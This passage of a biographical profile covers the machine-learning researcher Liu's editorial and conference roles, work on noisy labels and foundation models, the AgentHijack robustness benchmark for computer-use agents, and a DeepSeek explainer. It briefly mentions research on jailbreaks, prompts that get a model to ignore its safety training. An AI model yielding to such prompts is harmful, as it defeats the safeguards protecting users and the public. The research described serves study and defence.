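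Liu announced an appointment as an action editor of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) in January 2022. Liu also held a more senior post, co-editor-in-chief of *Neural Networks*, as of November 2025, according to BIMSA. Liu gives no start date for that post, but it probably began after September 2022, because an MBZUAI profile written after that month doesn't mention it. BIMSA also lists Liu as an associate editor of TMLR and five other journals, including *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, which published Liu and Tao's reweighting paper.

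Conferences matter at least as much as journals in machine learning, because researchers publish many of their main results there. Several reviewers read each paper. An area chair then weighs the reviews for a batch of papers and recommends which to accept. A senior area chair supervises a group of area chairs, checks that they apply similar standards and helps settle difficult cases. The programme chairs run the process and make the final decisions.

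Liu has moved up this ladder at most of the large conferences. The table combines equivalent titles, since some conferences call these people meta-reviewers.

| Conference | Area chair | Senior area chair |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2021, 2022, 2023 | 2024, 2025 |
| ICLR | 2022, 2023, 2024 | 2025, 2026 |
| ICML | 2022, 2023, 2024, 2025 | none listed |
| AAAI | 2019, 2020, 2023 | 2022, 2024, 2025, 2026 |
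| IJCAI | 2017, 2020, 2022, 2024 | 2021, 2025 |

NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML are the leading general conferences on machine learning, while AAAI and IJCAI cover AI more broadly. These conferences receive thousands of papers and need many senior area chairs, so each chair influences only a small part of the programme. ICLR named Liu a "notable" area chair in 2023.

Liu has had more authority at smaller regional meetings, as programme chair of the Australasian Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Brisbane in 2023 and programme co-chair of the Asian Conference on Machine Learning (ACML) in Taipei in 2025. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists Liu first among the four editors of the Brisbane proceedings, which independently supports the Brisbane role. Some of Liu's other conference jobs are organisational, such as handling local arrangements for a data-mining conference in Sydney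 in 2025 and co-chairing sponsorship for AAAI in 2026.

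## Work on large AI models and public statements

Undated author biographies on the trade site State of Digital Publishing and the business news site Startup Daily list "foundation model safety" among Liu's research interests. The phrase may date from January 2025, when Liu wrote an article for the general public, since news sites usually post such biographies alongside an article.

The phrase doesn't appear in biographies with firmer dates. These include Liu's own page, where the latest news is from March 2024, ACSW's profile, probably written for a January 2024 keynote, and a biography for a May 2025 symposium. BIMSA's November 2025 profile also omits it and lists 3D computer vision and AI for science instead. Liu's publications, events and grants are better evidence of a turn towards large models, and they suggest that Liu added this work to the older research rather than replacing it.

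In *Academic Talks*, Liu lists nine engagements in the first half of 2025. Five were about noisy labels or other mismatched data, and only one, a panel, has foundation models in its title.

### From wrong labels to wrong captions

One of those talks, in June 2025, was about "noisy correspondence", a version of the label-noise problem that matters for large models. Models that connect images with text learn from pairs, often photographs and captions collected from the web, and some of the captions don't match their images. Methods built for wrong class labels don't apply directly, because captions aren't chosen from a fixed list of classes.

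*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a book that Liu co-wrote, describes NCR, another group's method for training on photographs and captions when some pairs are mismatched. Networks tend to learn the regular patterns in their data first and memorise the errors later, so mismatched pairs still stand out early in training. NCR uses this difference to split the pairs into a clean group and a doubtful one. Training normally requires a photograph to match its own caption better than a wrong one by a set margin, and NCR relaxes that margin for doubtful pairs.

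Liu is the third of the book's six authors. Its chapter on foundation models is 26 pages long, while problems in the data get 50 pages and privacy and security get 40. The chapter covers jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), watermarks that identify where a text or image came from, false statements by models, causal reasoning, and the differences between open and proprietary models. Liu's group also published a study of jailbreaks in 2025.

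In May 2025 Liu and Kun Zhang were general chairs of the International Symposium on Trustworthy Foundation Models at MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi. The organisers promised "a particular emphasis on real-world deployment and governance", but the second day's talks were mostly technical. In one, Takashi Ishida of the University of Tokyo proposed using noise to detect leaked test answers, by writing questions with several correct answers and recording only one, chosen at random. If each question has two correct answers, a model that has never seen the answer key should score about 50% at best, so a much higher score suggests that the key leaked into its training data.

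Liu closed the International Symposium on Trustworthy Foundation Models and sat on its panel with Tomas Mikolov, who created the word-representation method word2vec, and two other researchers. The programme lists the speakers but not what they said on the panel.

Liu's other links to the subject are looser. Liu reports an advisory role on a 2025 journal issue about trustworthy foundation models. *Safety at Scale*, a survey by Ma, Gao and colleagues on the safety of large models and agents, has more than 30 authors, including Liu, so it is weak evidence of what Liu personally works on.

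### Pop-ups, lost connections and other nuisances

*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, ICML 2026) tests how computer-use agents cope with everyday disturbances. These agents are models that operate a computer as a person would, choosing a click or some typing after each new screenshot. Liu, affiliated with the Sydney AI Centre, is the fourth of six authors, and the first and corresponding authors are at Hong Kong Baptist University.

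Despite the title, nobody attacks the agent. Unlike the adversarial noise in Liu's Future Fellowship project, these disturbances happen by accident. Sun and colleagues sort nine of them by what they interfere with:

- what the agent sees: pop-ups, a changed screen resolution, stray marks, subtitles, and overlapping windows
- what happens between its actions: an accidental click, or an application that minimises itself
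- the state of the computer at the start: no network connection, or a login check

They applied each disturbance to the 369 tasks of OSWorld, an existing test that runs on a virtual computer, producing 3,321 tasks. An agent's robustness is its average score across every combination of task and disturbance. Agents had few steps to finish each task, and the paper gives the limit as 15 in one place and 10 in another.

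The table shows the percentage of tasks completed and lists three of the nine disturbances separately. The last column leaves out the undisturbed run, which Sun and colleagues include in their published averages. UI-TARS is a family of models specialised for operating computers, and AgentHijack-Agent is the paper's own system.

| Agent | Undisturbed | Pop-ups | Resolution change | Login check | Mean of nine disturbances |
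|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.21 | 10.28 | 11.69 | 10.48 | 18.13 |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 22.38 | 15.51 | 14.32 | 9.42 | 16.36 |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 16.20 | 13.09 | 10.03 | 8.31 | 12.80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 10.99 | 1.86 | 6.38 | 6.63 | 7.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11 | 5.20 | 6.98 | 7.81 | 5.56 |
| GPT-4o | 5.38 | 1.44 | 4.82 | 3.25 | 3.51 |
| GLM-4.5V | 4.24 | 0.86 | 3.68 | 3.12 | 2.92 |
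| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.23 | 1.41 | 2.54 | 2.54 | 2.26 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 3.97 | 0.77 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.37 |
| AgentHijack-Agent | 27.80 | 21.51 | 12.53 | 20.15 | 22.34 |

Every existing agent did worse on average when disturbed, but some disturbances did much more damage than others. Pop-ups, resolution changes and login checks each cut the score of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best of the nine, by more than half. Stray marks lowered it by less than a point, and a lost network connection by about two, presumably because many of the tasks don't need one. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored higher than the much larger UI-TARS-72B-DPO on undisturbed tasks but well below it with pop-ups, so a good score under ideal conditions doesn't guarantee robustness.

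The results for the general-purpose models are less informative, because these models could barely do the tasks to begin with. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 4.23% to 2.26%, or from about 16 tasks to eight. These models are also several generations old by late 2026, so the scores don't show how current agents would perform.

The individual failures are more informative. UI-TARS-1.5-7B clicked on pop-ups that weren't covering the button it needed. While it was creating a file, a stray click opened the Help menu, and it switched to the menu. When a window closed by accident, it treated this as a result of its last action. It kept trying even when it had no connection or password.

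AgentHijack-Agent is UI-TARS-1.5-7B with extra training and a helper. The training adapts GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts the same task several times and learns from the differences between attempts. Here each task got four attempts under varying disturbances. A success earned 1, a failure 0, and a badly formatted response cost a point. Each attempt then received the score

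advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation,

and training made the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. If one attempt in four succeeds, it scores about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all four fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, which is a serious problem for an agent that fails most tasks. Sun and colleagues therefore stored successful attempts and swapped one in whenever a whole group failed.

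The helper, called the onlooker, is a second copy of the retrained model with different instructions. Before a task begins, it checks the screen for known faults from a list and requests a reset if it finds a fault. During the task, it writes a short description of each change on the screen, which helps the agent recognise changes it didn't cause.

The new system beat UI-TARS-1.5-7B under all nine disturbances, by 4.2 points on average. It also gained 3.6 points on undisturbed tasks, so much of the improvement comes from being a better agent in general. Disturbances lowered the original model's score by 6.1 points on average and the new system's by 5.5. The clearest gains in robustness were on pop-ups and login checks, which account for over half of the total improvement. Resolution changes hurt the new system more than the original, lowering its score by 15.3 points compared with 12.5.

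The benchmark seems a more solid contribution than the remedy. Some of the remedy's smaller gains could be chance, since a score near 24% on 369 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Sun and colleagues also drew their 128 training tasks from AgentHijack itself, so the system may have scored higher because it had trained on similar tasks. The gain on login checks probably depends on the list of known faults and the option of a reset, and an agent on someone's own computer may have neither.

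### DeepSeek and who can afford AI research

Sun and colleagues credit GRPO to a paper on R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. Later that month, Liu explained the company's methods in an article for The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers. The University of Sydney's version is titled *DeepSeek*, and the Australian outlet CityNews republished the article as *How a small Chinese AI company is shaking up the world* (2025).

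R1 is a modified version of V3, which DeepSeek had released in December 2024. Liu put V3's "reported cost" at about US$5.58 million, against more than US$100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. DeepSeek also claimed to have used around 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips, while other companies may have used up to 16,000 of the more powerful H100s. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the US$5.58 million covers only the final training run, so developing the model cost more than that.

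Liu attributed the savings to two techniques. The first, sparsity, means that V3 uses only a small fraction of its roughly 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its responses, for any given input. DeepSeek found a new way to predict which parameters an input would need, and trained only those. If the fraction were 5%, each input would take about as much calculation as an ordinary model with 34 billion parameters. The second technique compresses the information V3 keeps in memory, making it easier to store and faster to retrieve.

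DeepSeek released its models and techniques under a licence that lets anyone download and modify them. Liu thought this might hurt some AI companies' profits but called it "great news for the broader AI research community". He wrote that university researchers had had "limited ability to carry out tests and experiments" because so much AI research needs enormous computing resources, and that cheaper methods could make such work significantly easier. Sparsity removes only part of this obstacle, because a computer running V3 must still store all 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek's small reasoning models, which Liu noted could run on home computers, were probably more immediately useful to a typical university lab. AgentHijack is an example of the research that small open models make possible. Most of its authors work at universities, and its system is a retrained version of an open model with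 about 7 billion parameters.

Liu was less sure what efficiency would do for those who already had plenty of computing power. Liu wrote that it was "unclear" whether DeepSeek's approach would lead to better models or only to cheaper ones.

"Machine learning should not be accessible only to those who can pay," Liu told MBZUAI in June 2023. Liu was talking about the cost of labelling data. Giant companies can pay people to label data carefully, while start-ups and non-profit organisations mostly can't. The remark is also an argument for Liu's own field, because methods that tolerate wrong labels let these organisations use cheaper data.

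### Liu's views on AI risk

Liu has made no easily found public statement on AI regulation, catastrophic risk or whether to slow AI development. The DeepSeek article doesn't discuss these topics, and no title on Liu's list of about 50 talks and panels from 2016 to June 2025 mentions them. Liu may still have addressed them in Chinese-language interviews or by signing open letters. Liu's research on jailbreaks and unreliable agents doesn't show a position, because people with very different views on these questions study the same problems. The book mentions "various safety concerns" about foundation models, but its table of contents has no section on regulation or on losing control of AI.

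Institutions have described Liu's work more broadly than Liu does. When Liu was a Eureka Prize finalist in 2023, the University of Sydney wrote that Liu "promotes the responsible and ethical use of AI". The Australian Museum's *Trailblazing leaders in science compete for top honours* (2023) credited Liu's teams with making AI "more accurate, fair and responsible" and said Liu's theories were "shaping how AI is developed and applied globally". Liu's own page refers instead to mathematical foundations for understanding models and to efficient learning algorithms.

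Fairness and ethics are harder to find in Liu's work than accuracy, which is a central aim of the noisy-label papers. Han and colleagues gave neither subject its own section in their book, reasoning that technology's social and moral implications need a separate examination. They do note that biased training data can make a model both unfair and unreliable.
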